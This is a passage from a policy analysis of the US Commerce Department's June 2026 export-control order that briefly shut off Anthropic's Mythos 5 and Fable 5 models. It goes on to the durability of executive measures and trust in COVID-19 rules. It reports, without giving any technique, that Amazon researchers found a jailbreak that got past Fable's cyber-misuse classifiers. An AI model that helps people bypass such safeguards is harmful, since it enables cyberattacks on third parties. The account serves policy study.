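Seven weeks before the speech, legal scholar Kevin Frazier warned in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that fear of catastrophic AI could make it normal for state and federal officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurred. He does not oppose planning for an AI emergency, and his earlier article, *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024), examined how state constitutions could keep state governments running after an AI disaster.

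Sanders was asking Congress to pass a law, which is the ordinary democratic route and not what Frazier warned about. But the phrase he used has a legal meaning when a president uses it. A future president who agreed with him could declare an emergency immediately, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to end it over a veto.

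## What happened when the US government shut off two AI models in June 2026?

The US government can stop an AI model without declaring an emergency. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to force two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide, about a day after a rival company's chief executive raised the alarm. It lifted the order 18 days later. No earlier US measure had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

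### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Both were versions of the same underlying system, which was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks, and the company set them to refuse many harmless requests as well. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

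Some officials were already uneasy, though. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post account of an earlier dispute over access to Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

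The events leading to the shutdown began at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also competes with it. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

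At 5:21 pm on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. It faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had switched off both models for everyone.

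### Two accounts of the same day

David Sacks, a Trump adviser, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a post on X on Saturday. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the flaw or paused access.

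Anthropic's account starts later in the day. A company source said the government called at 1 pm and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow. The company said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It later tested other models on the one case in which Fable had produced code to exploit a flaw, and all of them could do the same, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

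The government and Anthropic disagree about when the government first asked for help and how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. But the government had a reason to treat Fable differently. An administration official said that other models did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, so a jailbreak that unlocked Mythos's full abilities would be worse than the same jailbreak of a weaker system. Anthropic replied that this jailbreak had unlocked no such abilities. The most important factual question in the dispute is whether the technique could have done more than Amazon's examples showed, and outsiders have too little evidence to answer it.

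### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a tool of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Companies normally learn what they may export from published rules, but the bureau's regulations also let it tell a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it published broader rules.

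Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and invite comments before imposing it. Congress exempted export controls from this requirement, and the exemption (Civic Source, *50 U.S.C. § 4821*) also removes the usual right to have a court review an agency's decision. Secrecy and speed make sense for goods, since an exporter with months of warning could ship them before the rule took effect.

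The exemption may not settle the matter, because Lutnick also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. Four members of the House, two from each party, thought this power required its own interagency and public notice process. In their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it.

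A harder problem is whether using an AI model counts as an export at all. The regulations treat a company's release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But Fable's users send prompts and receive answers without seeing the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. The bureau said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

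The department could reply in two ways. First, access to a model might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because foreign developers can train their own models on a large number of its answers, a practice called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude software in the form that computers run. Second, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that some answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. However, Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answers.

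The letter also fits poorly with the regulation it cites, which covers military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick applied it to Canadians and the French too, without explaining which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

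### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Its senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

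The only lawsuit came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5 and sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond what any statute allowed and invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

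On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Four days later he ended the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

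By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. How much each concession mattered to Lutnick is not public.

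### Speed and stated reasons

The order worked quickly. The government went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in about a day, while Congress took eight days to pass even the CARES Act. The government could act this fast only because Anthropic ran the models on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled and had not released them for download.

But the government created some of the hurry itself. Officials knew the launch date, the NSA already wanted controls, and American and British government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before release. Officials could not have known about Amazon's jailbreak, but they knew somebody would probably find one, because Anthropic said so at launch. If they had decided before 9 June what kind of jailbreak would justify a recall, they would have had less to improvise on 12 June.

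The order does much worse at giving reasons. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The public had to rely on Sacks's posts, anonymous officials and a leaked copy of the letter. Public justification requires reasons that the people bound by a rule can examine and contest, and Anthropic's users had almost none. Even if the danger was classified, Lutnick could have stated what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. The four House members also asked him for those criteria.

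### Independent checks and proportionality

At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, said the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said that officials had evaluated the risks themselves and that this work belonged to CAISI, the government's AI testing office (S&P Global, 2026). He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter and said the law didn't require them to. His answers didn't make clear whether CAISI had examined the jailbreak before the letter went out.

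The outside evidence is also compromised. Amazon had a large stake in Anthropic's success but also had competing products, and the other five companies are unnamed. Katie Moussouris, a respected security specialist, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, but Anthropic had chosen her and given her the report. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers doubted the case for the order, but this is Anthropic's account of their view. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that letting companies' private, unvalidated claims decide public outcomes is the very definition of capture.

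Whether the order was proportionate depends on which account of the jailbreak is right. A pause of two or three weeks was well worth it if it stopped a usable cyberweapon, but far too much if the jailbreak only exposed a flaw that weaker models could also find. Rasser, who wants Congress to set up a review agency, suggests responding to a narrow jailbreak by requiring a patch and monitoring, and keeping emergency orders for acute threats.

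Shutting off Mythos 5 is hard to justify on the stated grounds. The jailbreak defeated Fable's safeguards, but Anthropic had vetted Mythos users and already given them a model with fewer safeguards. Fear of Chinese access would explain the decision better, and Fortune (2026) listed it among the administration's reported motives. But if that was the motive, a shorter list of approved users would have been enough from the start, and Lutnick settled on roughly that two weeks later. Organisations that had been using Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems lost access to it.

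### The chance of appeal

Anthropic could apply for a licence through the bureau's website, but Lutnick had given it no standard to meet. The other route was court, since the exemption from ordinary review doesn't stop judges from hearing claims that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers. Legion sued, claiming that officials had exceeded their powers, but dropped the case once access returned, so no judge ruled on whether using a model is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

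A short order is therefore hard to challenge, because it may end before a court can decide. The company with the strongest claim also had good reason not to sue, since it needed the same officials' approval to get back online. The law firm HSF Kramer drew that lesson, suggesting to clients that cooperation may bring faster and better results than litigation. This may be good advice for a company, but it leaves the legal limits of the power unclear.

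### Allies and customers

Foreign governments reacted more to their dependence on American AI than to the jailbreak. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight", according to Just Security. The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate. Dean Ball called the order "baffling" because it cut off close allies when the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, concluded that allies who build their operations on American AI leave themselves vulnerable to Washington's decisions.

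Some commentators put at least part of the blame on Anthropic. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, said that Amodei had brought the order on himself with his "fear mongering". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed that Anthropic had encouraged such controls but still thought the order was a significant step towards politicised, central control of computing. Anthropic repeated Amodei's call for a law that would let the government block a model through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

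### An order in the middle of a feud

Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and named the company a supply chain risk, a label no American business had received before. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled these measures illegal. She wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" (quoted in Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). An appeal looked likely.

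Lin's ruling concerned the Pentagon, so it doesn't prove that the Commerce Department was also retaliating. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, but the administration lifted it within three weeks, which would be unusual if it were retaliating. The administration also put pressure on OpenAI, with which it had good relations. HSF Kramer cites reports that in late June officials asked the company to release its new model, GPT-5.6, in stages, starting with approved organisations. But this was only a request, whereas the order to Anthropic was backed by criminal penalties.

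Because of the feud, the episode is poor evidence about how people respond to speed itself. Critics who suspected a grudge might have distrusted the same order after a year of hearings, and a fast order against a company on good terms with the White House might have caused much less alarm. No one can tell whether the shutdown prevented an attack. The episode does show that an administration has the power to shut off a model worldwide in an evening without a vote, a published reason or a judge's approval.

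The order also put pressure on other developers. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could make the next developer come forward for the voluntary review in Trump's executive order of 2 June. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not come forward.

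## Do measures made quickly last?

A measure's durability, meaning how long it stays in force and is enforced, seems to depend less on how quickly it was made than on its legal form, changes in the party in power, and interest groups. The Commerce Department lifted its June 2026 order against Anthropic after 18 days, and several other AI measures that executive branches made on their own were also short-lived. But US presidents have left most of their predecessors' executive orders in place, and parliaments have scrapped laws that took years to pass.

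### AI measures since 2023

The table compares four measures that an executive or agency made alone with two statutes.

| Measure | How it was made | How long it stood | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | The data protection authority's president signed an urgent order on 30 March 2023 | 29 days | OpenAI met the authority's conditions |
| Biden's Executive Order 14110 | The president signed it on 30 October 2023 | Almost 15 months | Trump revoked it on his first day in office |
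| AI Diffusion Rule | The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025 and invited comments afterwards | Four months | The department dropped it two days before companies had to comply |
| Order against state AI laws | Trump signed it on 11 December 2025 | No president has revoked it | States kept passing AI laws |
| Colorado's AI Act | The legislature passed it and the governor signed it in May 2024 | It had not yet applied on its first start date, in February 2026 | The legislature postponed it, and a court fight followed |
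| EU AI Act | Parliament and the member states agreed it over 39 months | In force since August 2024 | They postponed the rules for high-risk uses |

Italy's block was short because it worked. The authority, the Garante, objected to how OpenAI used personal data. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), its president acted alone and the other members ratified the block nine days later. They then gave OpenAI nine measures to carry out and offered to suspend the block once it had completed the first seven. Those seven included a privacy notice, a way for people to object to the use of their data and an age check. OpenAI completed them before the end of April. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the block with concrete changes to a product that hundreds of millions of people used.

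The slow part of the case failed in court. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, 19 months after the block. The Tribunale di Roma (2026), a civil court, annulled the fine because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction. Under EU data protection law, a company with a single European base deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's European base in February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty case. On the court's reasoning, the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland, but a final decision before the recognition would have avoided this objection.

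The Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek at short notice in January 2025, and that block was still in place in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum attributes the block to DeepSeek's failure to engage with European data protection rules. The Garante's two blocks were equally fast, but one lasted 29 days and the other more than 13 months, and the main difference between the cases was whether the company cooperated.

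Biden's order was not especially hasty, since his administration had announced in July 2023 that it was drafting one. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records the order's revocation on 20 January 2025. In the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump noted that he had rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in a single document, so the way Biden made this order can hardly explain its revocation. Part of the work survived. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up to carry out some of its duties under the order, became CAISI, the office that now tests companies' models.

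The Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued a week before leaving office, would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes how Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of export controls, told officials in May 2025 not to enforce it. A year later, the rule was still in the federal rulebook because the Commerce Department had announced its repeal but not carried it out, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The GAO also found that Kessler's instruction was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, as the law firm Pillsbury explains. Agencies have to send such rules to Congress, and the department had not done so.

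Trump's order against state AI laws, by contrast, has stayed in force without achieving its main aim. It directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened part of the states' federal funding. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) predicted that California would be hit hardest, since it had enacted more AI regulations than any other state. But a president can't repeal a state law, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against a moratorium on state AI rules. Six months after Trump signed the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI.

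The statutes have also faced difficulties. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats Colorado's law as the test case in the fight between the states and Washington, and the legislature had already postponed it under pressure from technology companies. But six well-known cases can't show how often such measures fail, and two of the three American executive measures ended because of the same change of president.

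### How long executive orders survive

Political scientists have much larger samples of executive orders. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) applied survival analysis to US executive orders from 1937 to 2013. This method estimates how likely something is to end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Orders were more likely to be revoked when the sitting president was ideologically far from the president who signed them. Orders signed while the other party controlled at least one chamber of Congress tended to last longer.

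In *Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript, Thrower found that presidents altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, and some orders fall into more than one group.

James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee report a much lower figure in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama’s executive orders* (2017). Later presidents had reversed only 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Harry Truman to Barack Obama, or 12%. Only 14% of those reversals came in a new president's first 60 days. Presidents reversed orders at about the same yearly rate whether they succeeded someone from the other party or their own. Pfiffner and Lee suggest this is because most orders are routine, while the few that set important policy keep changing.

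Much of the gap between 12% and 31% comes from what each study counts. Pfiffner and Lee looked only at reversals by later presidents. No president in their data reversed more than 64 orders, so they seem to have left out a 1986 order in which Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360. Lowande and Poznansky calculate in *Executive Action that Lasts* that this order accounts for about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's original data. The Reagan White House called the revoked orders obsolete or inactive, so their removal changed very little policy.

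Lowande and Poznansky also corrected Thrower's data, which had attributed 65 revocations to the wrong president, and reran the analysis. Most of the main effects could be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on which control variables they included. Disagreement between the two presidents was the most robust predictor. The finding about divided government is therefore less secure than the finding about party and ideology.

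They then ran a simpler test on about 6,400 non-ceremonial orders issued between 1937 and 2020, checking whether a president revoked each one during the next full presidential term. On average, an order had an 11% chance of being revoked in that term. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the order was issued when one party held both the White House and Congress.

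### Orders that leave something behind

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in orders whose results are hard to undo, such as those that sell land, move property or release secrets. A successor gains little from revoking such an order once it has been carried out. Over the whole period studied, presidents revoked 21% of these orders, compared with 30% of the others.

One case began in 2015, when Obama recalled tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and other military equipment from local police. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but by then the government had scrapped much of the equipment. In Michigan, the National Guard had used the vehicles for target practice. Obama had faced the same problem in reversing his own predecessor's policy in 2009, when he ordered the Guantánamo Bay prison to close within a year. His predecessor had filled it with detainees whom no court could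 easily try and few countries wanted, and Obama never managed to close it.

By this logic, restrictions on AI are easier to undo than permissions. A ban on a model or a limit on chip exports works only as long as officials enforce it, so a successor can end it by telling them to stop, as Kessler did. Permission to export chips is much harder to take back once a foreign company has installed them. A restriction can still have a lasting effect if it makes companies change their products, as in Italy, or creates an office that becomes useful to the next administration, as with CAISI.

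### Statutes and the groups that defend them

A legislature can also undo its own laws, but it needs a new majority in each chamber. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan, 2008) examines how long significant US laws lasted before Congress amended them. Laws written by strong, unified coalitions, whose members could entrench what they wanted, lasted longer than laws written by diverse ones.

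Thrower found that conflict between the branches made executive orders more durable, but Maltzman and Shipan found that it made laws less durable, which complicates the view that compromise makes policy last. The explanation may be that a president who expects opposition from Congress has reason to sign a moderate order that few people will want to revoke, while legislators who disagree may pass a law full of concessions that both sides hope to remove later. Amendment is also a looser measure of failure than revocation, because an amendment can strengthen a law.

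In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik argued that a reform lasts if it breaks up the institutions and alliances that supported the old policy and gives other groups a reason to invest in the new one. Airline deregulation in 1978 did both. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around the new freedom. The 1996 farm law was meant to make growers less dependent on government support, but it left the farm lobby and its allies on the congressional committees in place. When crop prices fell, Congress sent emergency payments, and in 2002 it brought back subsidies linked to prices.

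If Patashnik is right, an AI law would be more likely to last once companies had hired testing staff, independent auditors depended on the work and insurers had begun asking for the results. Biden's order had less than 15 months to build that support.

### Do voters punish presidents for acting alone?

If voters dislike unilateral executive action in itself, a president who bypasses Congress gives opponents an extra reason to reverse the measure. In three nationally representative survey experiments, Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski found that people reacted worse to a policy when the president had achieved it alone than when Congress had passed it (*The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, 2018). The difference was greatest among people who supported the president's aims.

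Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner reached a different conclusion in *Constitutional Qualms or Politics as Usual?* (2017). In five survey experiments, they found that Americans mostly judged unilateral action by whether they liked the policy and the president's party, and did not instinctively reject it as a threat to checks and balances.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Reeves and Rogowski show that presidents lose public support by acting unilaterally, while Christenson and Kriner show that partisanship and policy usually affect public opinion more. According to *Between Two Fires*, each pair has also published results that support the other's case. Reeves and Rogowski found that people accept unilateral action more readily when they approve of the president. Christenson and Kriner found that presidents take fewer unilateral actions when their approval is low, which suggests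 that they fear the public's reaction.

The penalty among supporters is the most worrying result for a president who wants to restrict AI, because people who want strict rules may still resent getting them by decree. But a survey experiment measures opinion a few minutes after someone reads about a policy. It doesn't show whether that person would still care at the next election, or would want the next president to abolish a rule they like. Public opinion can also protect existing executive orders. Thrower's manuscript finds that presidents alter fewer of these orders when public disapproval of the president is high.

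### Slow laws that fell and fast laws that stayed

Australia argued for years before adopting a carbon price, but long deliberation did not protect the law when one of the two main parties had promised to abolish it. Kevin Rudd, then leader of the opposition, and the state and territory governments commissioned a major review in 2007. Rudd became prime minister later that year, but the Senate rejected his scheme in 2009. His successor, Julia Gillard, promised before the 2010 election not to introduce a carbon tax. A committee with members from several parties then worked on a new plan, which Parliament passed in November 2011 and which took effect in July 2012. Mining companies and other large emitters campaigned against the scheme, and Tony Abbott, the opposition leader, made repeal the centre of his 2013 election campaign. He won, and Parliament repealed the law in July 2014.

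Broad support when a law passes doesn't guarantee that it will last either. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, to cover very large medical bills. The law passed by 328 votes to 72 in the House and 86 to 11 in the Senate. Many older people then discovered they would have to pay for it through a new surtax, and Congress repealed most of the law the following year.

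Some laws passed within days have lasted much longer than expected. The British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974. The Act let the police hold suspects for up to a week and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting these powers until a permanent terrorism law replaced them in 2001. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Congress authorised military force against those responsible, and presidents were still relying on that authorisation more than twenty years later.

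Entrenchment, the survival of a temporary measure after its reason has gone, is as much a failure as early repeal. Durability is good only if the measure is still needed. The Garante's block on ChatGPT was one of the shortest measures in the table and arguably the most successful.

### The effect of speed itself

The British and American examples suggest that how long a measure lasts depends more on its legal form than on how quickly it was made. Both legislatures acted within days, but they passed statutes, which opponents needed a new majority to repeal. A president can revoke an executive order just as easily whether it took a day or a year to write.

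A change of the party in power can itself end a measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces a rule that required federal contractors to tell employees they did not have to join a union. George H. W. Bush introduced it in April 1992, Bill Clinton reversed it in February 1993, George W. Bush restored it in February 2001 and Obama revoked it again in January 2009. Each version lasted until the other party took the White House, whether that was ten months or eight years. Nvidia, whose chips the Diffusion Rule covered, also opposed that rule, so it is hard to tell whether the change of party or industry pressure mattered more.

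To isolate the effect of speed, researchers would have to compare measures that have the same legal form but took different amounts of time to write. Andrew Rudalevige came close to this in *By Executive Order*, a study of how presidents and agencies draft orders. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* reports that Rudalevige found preliminary evidence that orders last longer when officials deliberate over them for longer. Rudalevige tentatively suggests that longer deliberation improves an order's quality and the consensus behind it. But orders that spend a long time with the agencies may also be more technical and less partisan, in which case they would have lasted anyway. Speed probably makes measures somewhat less durable, but nobody has shown that the effect is large.

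### How often presidents reverse orders

A yearly rate makes the figures easier to compare. If presidents revoke a share *p* of orders over *n* years, and the risk of revocation is the same every year, the yearly rate is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). The table gives the yearly rate for three shares.

| Basis for the estimate | Share revoked | Years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders issued from 1949 to 2013 | 31% | About 35 on average | About 1% |
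| Orders in the next presidential term | 11% | 4 | About 3% |
| The same, if the other party wins | About 15% | 4 | About 4% |

The 35 years is an estimate of how long the average order had been at risk by 2013, based on how many orders each president signed. The last row adds Lowande and Poznansky's effect for a change of party to their average. Therefore, 1 to 4% a year is defensible for executive orders in general, and the higher figures apply to recent ones.

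That range may be too low for an order signed today, because Lowande and Poznansky's data end in January 2021. In his first year George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's 364 orders, or 7%. Obama revoked 3% of Bush's, and Trump revoked 4% of Obama's. But on 20 January 2025 Trump rescinded 78 orders and memoranda. Biden had signed 162 executive orders, so even if only half of the 78 were orders, Trump revoked 24% of Biden's orders in a day, and if all of them were, he revoked 48%. If that happened at every change of party, and the White House kept changing parties every four years as it has since 2017, the yearly rate would be about 7 to 15%.

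All these rates count only formal revocations, so they would exclude the Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department stopped enforcing but did not formally revoke. They also include many routine orders that no successor would bother to revoke. An order that strictly limits AI companies would be more controversial than most, so its risk of revocation is probably towards the top of the range.

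## What did COVID-19 emergency measures do to public trust?

COVID-19 provides the best recent evidence of how people react when governments act before deliberating. In early 2020, dozens of governments closed schools, shops and borders within weeks, many of them under emergency powers. Trust in government generally rose at first and fell as the restrictions continued. The studies that come closest to showing cause and effect link the fall to compulsion, long restrictions, vague communication and unequal treatment. There is much less evidence that the speed of the first decisions reduced trust.

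### Trust from 2020 to 2026

In July 2020 Shaun Goldfinch and colleagues surveyed about 500 people in each of Australia and New Zealand, and around 80% agreed that their government was generally trustworthy. About three-quarters said its handling of the pandemic had increased their trust. Damien Bol and colleagues compared western Europeans surveyed just before their country locked down with others surveyed just after, and found that lockdowns increased trust in government and support for the party in power. Political scientists call this a rally effect, the tendency of people to support their leaders when a danger threatens everyone.

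Eurofound's *Trust in national institutions is falling* (2022) reports surveys in which people across the EU rated their trust in institutions from 1 to 10. Between spring 2020 and spring 2022, average trust in national governments fell by 24.5%, compared with 10.2% for health care systems and 8.1% for the police.

Two other series have more recent data. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) covers mostly rich democracies and gives the share of people who rate their trust in the national government at 6 or more out of 10. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* tracks how many US adults are at least fairly confident that scientists act for the public good. The latest Pew survey had 5,111 respondents and a margin of error of 1.7 points (Pew Research Center questionnaire, 2026). The 2023 figure for scientists comes from *The surprising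 truth about trust in science*, and the EU figures come from Eurofound's *Trust matters*.

| Measure | Early reading | 2023 | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans with confidence in scientists | 87% (April 2020) | 73% | 77% (published January 2026) |
| People in OECD countries who trust their national government | 43.2% (2021) | 40.8% | 42.7% (2025) |
| Trust in health care systems, EU, out of 10 | 6.2 (2020) | 5.8 | 5.8 (2024) |
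| Trust in the police, EU, out of 10 | 6.4 (2020) | 5.9 | 5.9 (2024) |

COVID-19 rules probably caused only part of these falls. Consumer prices in the EU were rising by nearly 8% a year in March 2022, and 53% of Eurofound's respondents that spring had difficulty making ends meet, up from 45% a year earlier. The falls also look larger when measured from spring 2020, which was close to the peak of the rally. In a 2016 Pew survey, 76% of Americans had confidence in scientists, about the same as now.

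Americans lost confidence in more than just the people who made or defended health rules. Between 2020 and 2023, confidence fell in all eight groups that Pew Research Center asked about, including journalists and business leaders. However, confidence in scientists fell very unevenly between the parties. Among Republicans, it fell 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly recovered. In the latest survey, 65% of Republicans had confidence in scientists, compared with 90% of Democrats.

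The United States doesn't take part in the OECD survey, but the Partnership for Public Service's *How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies* reports Americans' answers to an identical question. In spring 2026, 27% said they trusted the federal government, slightly fewer than in 2025. The pandemic is unlikely to explain such a recent fall.

### How compulsion changed willingness

To measure the effects of compulsion, researchers need to follow the same people over time. Schmelz and Bowles (2021), in *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism*, surveyed 2,653 Germans in April and May 2020 and again in October and November, before any vaccine was available. They asked people how willing they would be to get vaccinated if the government recommended it but left it voluntary, and if the government made it mandatory and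 checked compliance.

About two-thirds of people were willing to get vaccinated under a voluntary policy, and that share hardly changed between spring and autumn. But the share who fully agreed to get vaccinated under a mandate fell from 44% to 28%. Of those who had mostly or fully agreed in spring, 40% no longer did by autumn. Daily infections in Germany rose fifteenfold over the same months, which should have made a mandate look more reasonable. Another German survey, *Attitudes on voluntary and mandatory vaccination against COVID-19*, found a similar gap in summer 2020, when about 70% would have accepted a vaccine voluntarily but only half supported a mandate.

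Schmelz and Bowles suggest several reasons. Some people resist being controlled, even when they would have made the same choice themselves. Others wanted to get vaccinated to protect their neighbours, and a mandate takes away the chance to do so by choice. People may also suspect that a vaccine must be bad if the government has to force it on them. People whose trust in public institutions fell between the two surveys were more likely to turn against compulsion.

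Their model shows why having fewer people willing to be vaccinated could matter a great deal. Let *f* be the share of the population already vaccinated, and *p*(*f*) the share that wants the vaccine after seeing how many others have had it. People tend to copy one another, so *p* rises with *f*. In each period, everyone who wants the vaccine and hasn't had it gets it. Vaccination therefore keeps spreading as long as *p*(*f*) is greater than *f*, and stops when the two are equal.

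Compulsion lowers *p* at every level of *f*. It also makes *p* rise more slowly as *f* increases, because a neighbour who gets a compulsory vaccine may not believe in it. A voluntary campaign can start with modest support and still reach its target, but if it stalls, only enforcement will reach the target.

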